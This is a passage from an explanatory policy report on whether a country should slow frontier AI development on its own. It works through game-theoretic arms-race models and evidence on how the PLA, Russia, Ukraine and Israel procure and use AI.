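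## What arms-race models say about holding back alone

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when one country's restraint is futile. Its models are much simpler than any real rivalry, and none can predict what China would do if the United States slowed down. They are useful because they show how much of the dispute depends on a few assumptions, above all about how dangerous racing is.

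### The game in which restraint is futile

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. The table uses invented numbers, with the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that opponents of a slowdown usually have in mind. A country that holds back alone cuts its own payoff from 2 to 0, raises its rival's from 2 to 4, and gives the rival no reason to slow down.

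These payoffs ignore the danger of the technology. Suppose that whenever either country races, or both do, there is a probability *r* of a disaster that leaves each country with −10 instead of its usual payoff. The country's own payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | −10*r* |
| Country races | 4 − 14*r* | 2 − 12*r* |

If *r* is above 1/14, or about 7%, racing against a rival that holds back now yields less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But racing is still the best reply to racing unless disaster is certain, since 2 − 12*r* is greater than −10*r* whenever *r* is below 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, the structure that Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence.

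In this game, each country must decide how far to trust the other. The trust it needs falls quickly as the danger rises.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Best reply to a rival that holds back | How likely the rival's restraint must be before holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Holding back never pays |
| 10% | Hold back | 82% |
| 20% | Hold back | 47% |
| 30% | Hold back | 30% |

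Nobody knows the true value of *r*, so each government acts on its own estimate. If Washington's estimate is 20% and Beijing's is 3%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington's best choice is then to race too, even though it thinks a disaster quite likely. In this game, American fear of AI does not produce mutual restraint unless Chinese leaders share enough of it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out a similar threshold for superintelligence. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster must exceed 50% before mutual restraint is stable. The threshold falls to 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that building such an AI amounts to using it, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds.

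How bad it is to lose to the rival does not change these thresholds, but it does change how much trust a country needs. If falling behind scored −5 instead of 0 in the example above, a country that put *r* at 20% would have to be 76% sure that its rival would also hold back, up from 47%. Ash is therefore right that misplaced trust could be very harmful, but that alone does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

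*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The gain from accelerating alone is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much more first place is worth than second. For example, if acceleration raises that chance from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Mutual caution is stable only if the expected harm from acceleration is greater than this gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

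Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that a different assumption could change the result, and in the example above it does. If each racing country independently has a probability *r* of causing disaster, the combined probability when two race is 2*r* − *r*². Holding back then removes part of the danger, and once *r* exceeds 1/6, or about 17%, it is the better choice even against a rival that races. This argument for slowing down alone to avoid an accident at home doesn't depend on trusting any other country.

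### Jervis's security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account of how the security dilemma can lead two countries into an arms race even when neither wants to dominate the other. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main cause of this dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to react to every ambiguous threat, and can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that their country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. People now disagree in much the same way about how much of an AI lead a country can safely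 lose.

In his theory, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Very dangerous: states seeking only safety behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states can often find compatible policies |
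| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Aggression is possible, but the build-up gives warning | Very stable |

An arms race tends to die down when defence has the advantage. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of offence, then when one side spends an extra dollar, the other responds by spending 50 cents more. The first side then adds perhaps 25 cents, and the increases keep shrinking towards zero. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, each increase is larger than the one before.

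It is unclear whether AI favours offence or defence. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders repair the flaws first. Cheap drones could help an army cross a border or stop one from crossing it. Superintelligence would favour offence if the first country to build it could disable its rivals before they caught up, but people disagree about whether a country could do that.

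Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart because the same general-purpose model can plan an attack or protect a power station. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a precaution one country considers reasonable may look aggressive to another. Frontier AI therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and governments that believe in a decisive first-mover advantage will act as if they were in the top left corner.

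States may build up their forces because they believe attackers have the advantage, even if they are wrong. Before the First World War, most European leaders expected a quick victory for whoever attacked first, so they built up their armies and rushed to mobilise. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought the European powers could have been secure behind strong defences if they had understood their own weapons. Exaggerated claims about what an AI lead can achieve might cause the same mistake.

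A slowdown rule could make a state's intentions clearer by limiting work on more capable models while allowing defensive uses of existing ones. But Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, a state must make large concessions to prove its motives are peaceful, so a modest slowdown might be too small a concession to reassure anyone. Even a convincing slowdown would show only the present government's intentions, since, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

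### Trading safety for speed

Governments and companies can also cut corners on safety without abandoning it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

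A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

The table gives the chance that a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 1 ends in disaster, based on their formulas.

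| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are useful only for comparison, because the model lets a team take any risk, even an absurd one. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Having fewer teams usually does too, but it can increase the danger when capability matters more and each team knows only its own. The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to take chances. The danger also falls as capability becomes more important relative to risk-taking. For example, the 50% in the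 first row would fall to zero if capability ranged from 0 to 2.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.3, that is 30% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at an enmity of 0.5. Amodei similarly claims that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, but in this model a given lead allows more safety when the rivals fear each other's victory less. Better relations with China could therefore improve American safety as much as a larger lead would.

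### What rivals know and how far behind they are

Later work found that ignorance is not always safest. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied races for powerful military technology that might cause a disaster affecting every state. They found that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. Learning about a rival's capability can reduce the danger if the states find they are far apart, because they then compete less. It can increase the danger if they find they are close, because they then have more reason to neglect safety.

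The auditors that a slowdown rule would need may reassure a rival by confirming that a country has held back, but they may encourage the rival to speed up if they reveal that the country's lead is small. They could reduce this problem by certifying that companies are obeying the limit without publishing how capable their unreleased models are.

A country that is behind may also be tempted to deploy a technology before it has learned to control the risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states do this. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it accepts the risk to try to get ahead. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it no longer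 needs to take that risk.

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it rushes, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Rushing makes sense if the laggard thinks losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5%, it must think losing is more than two-thirds as bad.

If the leader slows down, a hostile rival that was hopelessly behind could get close enough to gamble. A government that holds back should therefore worry about its rival becoming reckless well before the rival draws level. It might also offer the rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a laggard will sometimes give up one technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it.

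Safety research can also backfire. Stafford and his colleagues found that when competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt competitors to deploy them, which may cancel the benefit or even increase the danger. This is a reason to be careful about using a slowdown to make a dangerous weapon only slightly safer.

### Two models of slowing down alone

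Two papers from 2026 deal more directly with a leading country that holds back while its rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that may race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. They assume that a state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

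The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which capability strongly affects who wins. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| How bad a disaster is, compared with how good a safe win is | States are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equally large | Both race | Both race |
| Twice as large | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
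| Five times as large | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Ten times as large | Both pause | Both pause |

When a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does best to pause even though the laggard races. The pause doesn't stop the laggard, whose chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. When a disaster is five times as bad, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. A clear lead thus removes the problem of trust that two equal states would face.

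That is encouraging for supporters of a slowdown, but a "pause" in this model is quite mild. A leader that pauses still wins 62% of the time against a laggard that races, so the model better describes a country with a large lead slowing down than one stopping completely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence is mainly Western statements, polls and summits, which reveal little about how Chinese leaders judge the danger. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

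*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower month by month. The follower advances by doing its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. It has less to absorb as the gap narrows, so a lead can last longer than you would expect from simple arithmetic.

In a simplified version, the follower is six months of progress behind and moving at the leader's pace, with 80% of its progress coming from the leader's work. If the leader halts, the follower slows to 60% of its old pace once it has closed half the gap, and to little more than 20% near the end, so it takes about 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the leader continues at half speed, its lead shrinks towards about two and a quarter months of progress but never disappears. The leader loses its lead for good only if it moves more slowly than the follower could through its own research alone. However, if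 the leader later had to halt completely with this smaller lead, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12.

These results are much more favorable to a slowdown than the formula for a rival whose pace is fixed, in which a six-month lead lasts only a year if the leader moves at half speed. But Gan took the 12 months a follower needs to catch up from the AI Futures Project, then worked backwards to find how much the follower must be absorbing, which came to 81% of its initial progress. If followers absorb less than that, the lead runs out sooner.

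Gan also estimates how a slowdown would affect the risk of global catastrophe, in a scenario where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of causing one. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces the risk to 29%, while a mutual 12-month pause reduces it to 27%. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month mutual pause reduces the risk to 7%.

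These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both countries' systems, for example by defending everyone against them. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. A slowdown by the leader alone can look nearly as good as an agreement only if the leader can later contain its rival's AI.

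The effect of a national rule also depends on when it slows development. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but increases the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling causes most of its delay late in development, when the follower can catch up to the leader's very capable models. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly avoids much of this problem.

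### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but American companies mostly set their own pace, and they are racing one another as well as China. Congress can solve the race among American companies by law. In the first table, a fine of more than 2 on anyone who races would make holding back the better choice whatever competitors did, but Congress can't impose that fine on a foreign army.

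A national rule could therefore reduce the danger from competition between domestic companies even if foreign rivals ignored it. But politics might make the rule hard to keep. Roussel and colleagues point out that presidents face an election every four years and may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest.

Apart from Gan's, the models of slowing down largely leave out copying from the leader, which determines how far a slowdown at home also slows foreign laboratories. Most also have countries choose only once, whereas governments can change course every few months. Suppose the original prisoner's dilemma is repeated, and each country holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. The first country to race gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, so mutual restraint can hold if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another.

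The threat to resume racing is weaker if one side might win outright in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues model this by ending their repeated game when someone builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if that is unlikely in any one round and the rewards for caution are reasonably high until then. A slowdown agreed years before AGI looks possible may therefore be easier to keep than one agreed when both sides think they are close to building it.

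Rivals also need to notice cheating in time. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance is enough to deter it, because a country caught cheating loses the benefits of cooperation. But if both countries keep adding chips during a pause, cheating becomes quicker. A follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause needs less than six months two years later.

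The models also describe a race to one decisive technology. Most military AI development is not a race of this kind, and better targeting software is unlikely to cause a disaster that harms both sides equally. For such software, *r* may be well below 7%, which would leave governments in the original prisoner's dilemma. Two countries could have good reason to restrain frontier AI together and still compete over drones.

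### What a slowdown rule does in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, making the rule public doesn't help, because a rival that sees the country holding back still prefers the payoff of 4 from racing to the 3 from holding back too. An unconditional rule leaves the country worse off and its rival free to race. A rule that lapses unless the rival matches it has a better chance of restraining the rival, if the country can resume development before it has lost too much.

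In an assurance game, a country needs much less confidence in its rival to hold back if the rival sees the rule before choosing. Suppose both governments think the chance of disaster is 10%. If they choose at the same time, the country should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. If it goes first with a rule that the rival can verify, it needs to be only 45% sure that the rival will also hold back, because the rival would certainly race if the country raced first.

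The country needs even less confidence that its rival will hold back if it can detect racing and resume development in time to limit the damage. If resuming in time raised its payoff from −1 to 0.5, it would need to be only 12% sure. A public rule with independent checks and clear conditions for speeding up again could therefore be worth trying even if the rival probably won't follow. These percentages depend on invented payoffs, and mutual restraint is stable only if both governments think the danger is high enough.

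If each country that races adds its own risk of disaster, the home government may have reason to adopt the slowdown rule whatever its rival does. In the example, it has reason to do so once it estimates that its own racing has more than a 17% chance of causing a disaster. The rival's armed forces may then gain an advantage, but the country still does better than it would by racing.

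## What foreign militaries want from AI and what a lead is worth

The public evidence, which is best for China, suggests that foreign armed forces mostly buy or adapt software that companies have already built. Opponents of a slowdown often speak as if these forces were building the most capable AI themselves. Small models, or models several years old, could do much of what they want. Cyberattack is the clearest exception, and a lead in frontier AI now matters most there.

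### What the PLA has tried to buy

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentised warfare". According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the term covers AI in weapons, command, logistics and "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it).

*China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed public picture of what this means in practice. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from Chinese companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger collection. They then read many of the requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most of those for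 drones and other robots to a later study.

The PLA asked for AI in every domain of war. It wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on their targets, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and calculate the orbits of satellites. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and a library of material for deepfakes, including text in at least ten languages. Many requests were much more mundane, such as forecasts of tides and fog, licence-plate readers, and cameras to guard military bases.

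Some of these requests match known Chinese weaknesses. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's Achilles heel, and expects the PLA to struggle in wartime to find and strike targets it has not planned for. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in software that supports commanders' decisions because it doesn't fully trust its officers' judgement. A military can work on these problems whether or not anyone is racing to build superintelligence.

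Probasco and colleagues found no PLA requests for major weapons systems, and many projects had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests prototypes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in the same two years. The 2,090 that gave a value totaled only $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Scott Alexander's figures imply that training a model such as GPT-6 costs about $25 billion, so these contracts together would have paid for about 2% of one. The PLA was therefore not building a frontier model with this money, though it may spend far more in secret.

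McFaul and colleagues then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors", which they define as companies that do not report being owned by the state. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. State-owned companies or research institutes with ties to the defence sector still made up 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, and many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal links to the state. But the PLA clearly draws on China's civilian AI industry, so progress there can reach the PLA without a separate military programme.

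### The turn to commercial models

The newer records name specific models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. These documents were a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Much of the rest, though, presumably concerned ordinary supplies.

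In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint investigation with more recent examples. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises its findings on the PLA:

| Date | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
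| May 2026 | Four Chinese model families, running on an internal network with no internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They judged with "moderate confidence" that the visits were a sign of a link between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors had discussed.

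All the models in these notices come from companies, and many are open-weight, so the PLA can run them on its own isolated networks. The claim that foreign armed forces are building the most capable AI is therefore mostly wrong about China. This is only partly reassuring, because the PLA does not need to build a nearly frontier model if it can download one.

### What procurement records cannot show

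A request shows what someone in the PLA wanted but doesn't establish what soldiers now use. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the bids led to anything workable or whether forces adopted it. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The public record also probably over-represents small, experimental projects, because its open requests are aimed partly at companies new to military work. It omits classified contracts, so a secret programme to build a frontier model would not appear in either CSET study. Such a programme would, however, need so many chips and so much power that foreign intelligence services might notice it.

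Technical claims need the same caution. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, an analysis of the PLA's use of generative AI for intelligence, warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do. It describes a 2024 project in which researchers from the PLA and civilian universities adapted Llama 13B, a fairly small model from the American company Meta, to analyse publicly available information. The researchers thought current language models made things up too often to be used directly in this work. Recorded Future concluded it was unclear how far the PLA would integrate the technology or how well it would work.

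Some Chinese papers are less careful. The Jamestown Foundation cites one that says DeepSeek is small enough to run on drones. Another says that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous craft but that the "more compact" V3 would suit them. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either would need the memory of at least nine Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers may have meant the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, but such papers don't prove that the PLA runs DeepSeek on its drones.

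### Russia, Ukraine and Israel

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has no company near the frontier, yet its army has found uses for AI in Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold for robots and cameras. Wreckage is better evidence of a drone's hardware than of how well its software works. Evidence on Russia is also generally thinner than evidence on China, and it often comes from Ukraine, its enemy.

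*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a paper from August 2026, describes a military learning community in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and develop systems together. A Chinese state-owned company has also supplied Russia with materials for attack drones in violation of sanctions, according to *China & Taiwan Update, September 15, 2026* (Ha 2026). An American limit on training frontier models would not affect the exchange of lessons or the supply of materials.

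Ukraine has gone furthest in putting small models on drones. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. With onboard guidance, the pilot selects a target while the link still works, and the drone follows it the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Ukrainian developers built this guidance by training small models on small datasets so that they would run on cheap chips.

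Israel's best-known military AI systems rank or suggest targets. According to a 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, one called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. The Israeli military disputed this and described the system as a database that analysts use to compare sources. On either account, its usefulness depended mainly on the surveillance records Israel had collected and how carefully officers checked the results, neither of which a more capable chatbot would provide.

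### Which uses need a frontier model

Some military uses of AI require far more capable models than others. The last column of this table gives a rough judgement of how much a slowdown at the frontier would delay each use.

| Use | What it needs | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to a chosen target | A small vision model on the drone | Almost none |
| Finding vehicles or ships in images | A small specialised model and many labelled images | Almost none |
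| Translating and sorting intelligence | An older or medium-sized language model | Small |
| Planning operations | Unclear, though more capable models may help | Some |
| Weapons research | A very capable model, plus simulation software and physical tests | Possibly large |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | A very capable model that can work alone for hours | Large |

Guiding a drone is a narrow problem. The software has to recognise the same vehicle from one video frame to the next and keep it centred. A small image-recognition model with three million parameters takes up about six megabytes. A frontier model would have to run in a distant data centre, and the drone could lose contact with it. Even with a perfect link, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in the half second it might wait for an answer.

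A cyberattack is a long series of tasks. The attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, get past the defences and move through an unfamiliar network. If an AI agent needs 20 steps and succeeds at each 95% of the time, it completes the attack 36% of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. A modest improvement in a model can therefore turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works.

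China is not far behind in AI for cyberattacks. An American developer found that in September 2026, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee cite this finding in the foreword to the November report. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

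Even in cyber operations, attackers do not always need the newest model, because good tools and poor defences can make up for a weaker one. The same foreword describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The value of AI to weapons research is harder to judge. The Jamestown Foundation reports that a senior engineer at the institute behind two of China's carrier-based fighters said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. The team could be using it for anything from tidying up reports to proposing new designs. Some weapons research needs computing power more than language models. PLA-linked buyers have sought Nvidia chips for nuclear simulation, according to the Taiwanese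 news site Newtalk (2026). An AI that could do original engineering would be a great help, but someone would still have to build and test its designs.

The value of a more capable model is least certain in planning. The PLA has asked for systems that use large models to predict political events and help commanders respond. A more capable model may give better advice or just be more persuasive when it is wrong. Armies cannot easily check such advice, because major wars are rare and no two are alike. According to Recorded Future, PLA researchers warned in 2024 that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems in command could have catastrophic consequences.

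### Why a slowdown would hardly affect drones

A drone's vision model falls far below any cap on frontier training. The methods for training one are public, and so are many finished models. Developers most need video of real targets in smoke, in bad weather and under camouflage, which armies at war collect every day.

Frontier models can help somewhat in building small models by writing code, labelling images and generating training examples. PLA researchers have used outputs from American models to train small specialised systems that run locally, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). But today's frontier models already do much of this, and a slowdown would delay better ones but leave the current ones available.

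Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't expect it to hold back foreign drones. But American drone makers could keep training small models too, so opponents can't assume that the home country would lose every military use of AI.

### From a better model to a stronger army

Jones and colleagues point out that equipment and technology do not translate directly into military effectiveness. They interviewed serving personnel and officials from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries, most of whom would face the PLA in a war. By their account, the PLA has purged many of its operational commanders, bought defective equipment from corrupt suppliers, and falsified training certificates and maintenance records. AI trained on false maintenance records would give false confidence. Each unit also has both a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree during a battle. The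 researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, but they also found that the PLA has improved almost across the board.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends largely on how much the innovation costs and how far its armed forces have to change to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers better. In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine and expected commercially developed AI to spread quickly, reducing the advantage of having it first.

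The United States shows that a country can lead in AI models and still be slow to use them. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks his department has historically under-deployed AI. The department is now trying to catch up, partly by putting commercial language models on its classified networks.

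An invented example shows why this matters to a slowdown. In it, American companies are eight months ahead, and the rival takes half as long as the US military to put a new model into service. The models' ages are measured against the best model American companies would have had without a slowdown.

| Armed forces | Best model available | Time to put it into service | Age of the models troops use |
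|---|---|---|---|
| American, no slowdown | Newest | 24 months | 24 months |
| Rival | 8 months old | 12 months | 20 months |
| American, after a slowdown that costs 6 months | 6 months old | 24 months | 30 months |
| American, after the same slowdown but with faster adoption | 6 months old | 12 months | 18 months |

In the first two rows, the country with the better laboratories has the older software at the front. The slowdown makes this worse, but faster adoption more than makes up for it. Research and adoption compete for chips. If they didn't compete for resources, the United States could adopt AI faster without slowing down and keep the extra six months. West Point's Modern War Institute notes that turning a general model into a tool for logistics or target recognition takes a great deal of computing power and repeated experiment. A cap on research could free some computing power for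 this work.

The bottleneck may lie outside the model. Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the race to deploy AI the "wrong race" and argue that advantage comes from collecting good data, building models on it and getting them into military systems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects any edge in model performance to be short-lived and says the longer contest will be over energy, chips and networks. Production also matters. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones in 2025, and better software could not have replaced them.

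### When a small lead could be decisive

The opposite view is that a sufficiently capable AI would make all these obstacles unimportant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI research suddenly accelerates. Others think a lead is already decisive in cyber operations. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wrote in the Financial Times that the consequences of losing the AI arms race "are no longer theoretical" (quoted in the NonZero Newsletter).

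Recent wars offer little evidence that a small technical lead wins by itself. When Ukraine first fired Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, about 70% of the shells hit their targets. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, only 6% did, according to 2024 written testimony to Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute. Russia then responded to Ukrainian jamming with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which use no radio signal that can be jammed, and Ukraine soon copied them.

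Technology still made a large difference in that war. A June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn is titled *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. But Ukraine's drones were cheap, and its developers and soldiers had to keep changing them as Russia responded. The country that adapts fastest may gain more than the one with the most capable model.

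Israel's experience supports the same conclusion. It had far better technology than Hamas and some of the world's most intensive surveillance, yet Hamas surprised it on 7 October 2023. The 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of what a large lead can do, is also less clear evidence than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so devastating because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as failing to prepare their positions properly, and that the same weapons would have achieved less against a more skilful army.

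The strongest case for a decisive lead is in cyber operations, because software needs no factory and an attack can spread within hours. A country that is briefly ahead could also leave hidden access in a rival's networks that outlasts the lead. In the main wartime precedent, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems on the day of the 2022 invasion and disrupted Ukrainian military communications, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Those hackers didn't have today's AI, so the precedent doesn't rule out a much more damaging attack.

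A country with a cyber lead can also use it for defence, by finding and repairing flaws before a rival's model can find them. If the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model fairly measures the American lead in this field, and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, the lead would last ten months at half speed. That is enough time to repair many important systems, but only if their owners install the repairs, which hospitals and water companies are often slow to do.

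None of these wars involved AI that could manage its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a disagreement over how quickly advanced AI would spread. People who expect rapid diffusion think advanced systems could learn on the job, adapt to an organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion think regulation, liability, infrastructure and the difficulty of changing organisations will delay the adoption of even very capable systems. Horowitz and Kahn take the second view in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, which urges the United States to adopt existing AI widely instead of chasing superintelligence. Their doubt that superintelligence was near looks weaker after the progress of 2026, but their argument for adoption doesn't depend on it.

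Armies could test, on a small scale, the view that AI advances quickly become military advantages by measuring how long a new model takes to reach ordinary units. If AI agents cut that time from two years to two months by writing the connecting software, checking it and training the users, a lead in models would start to give an army an advantage in combat. Factories would take longer to change, and commanders would still have to decide how far to trust the results. If the time barely falls even as models improve greatly, a lead of a few months in frontier models will be worth much less to an army than advocates of this view suppose.

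## How much foreign AI progress depends on the leading country

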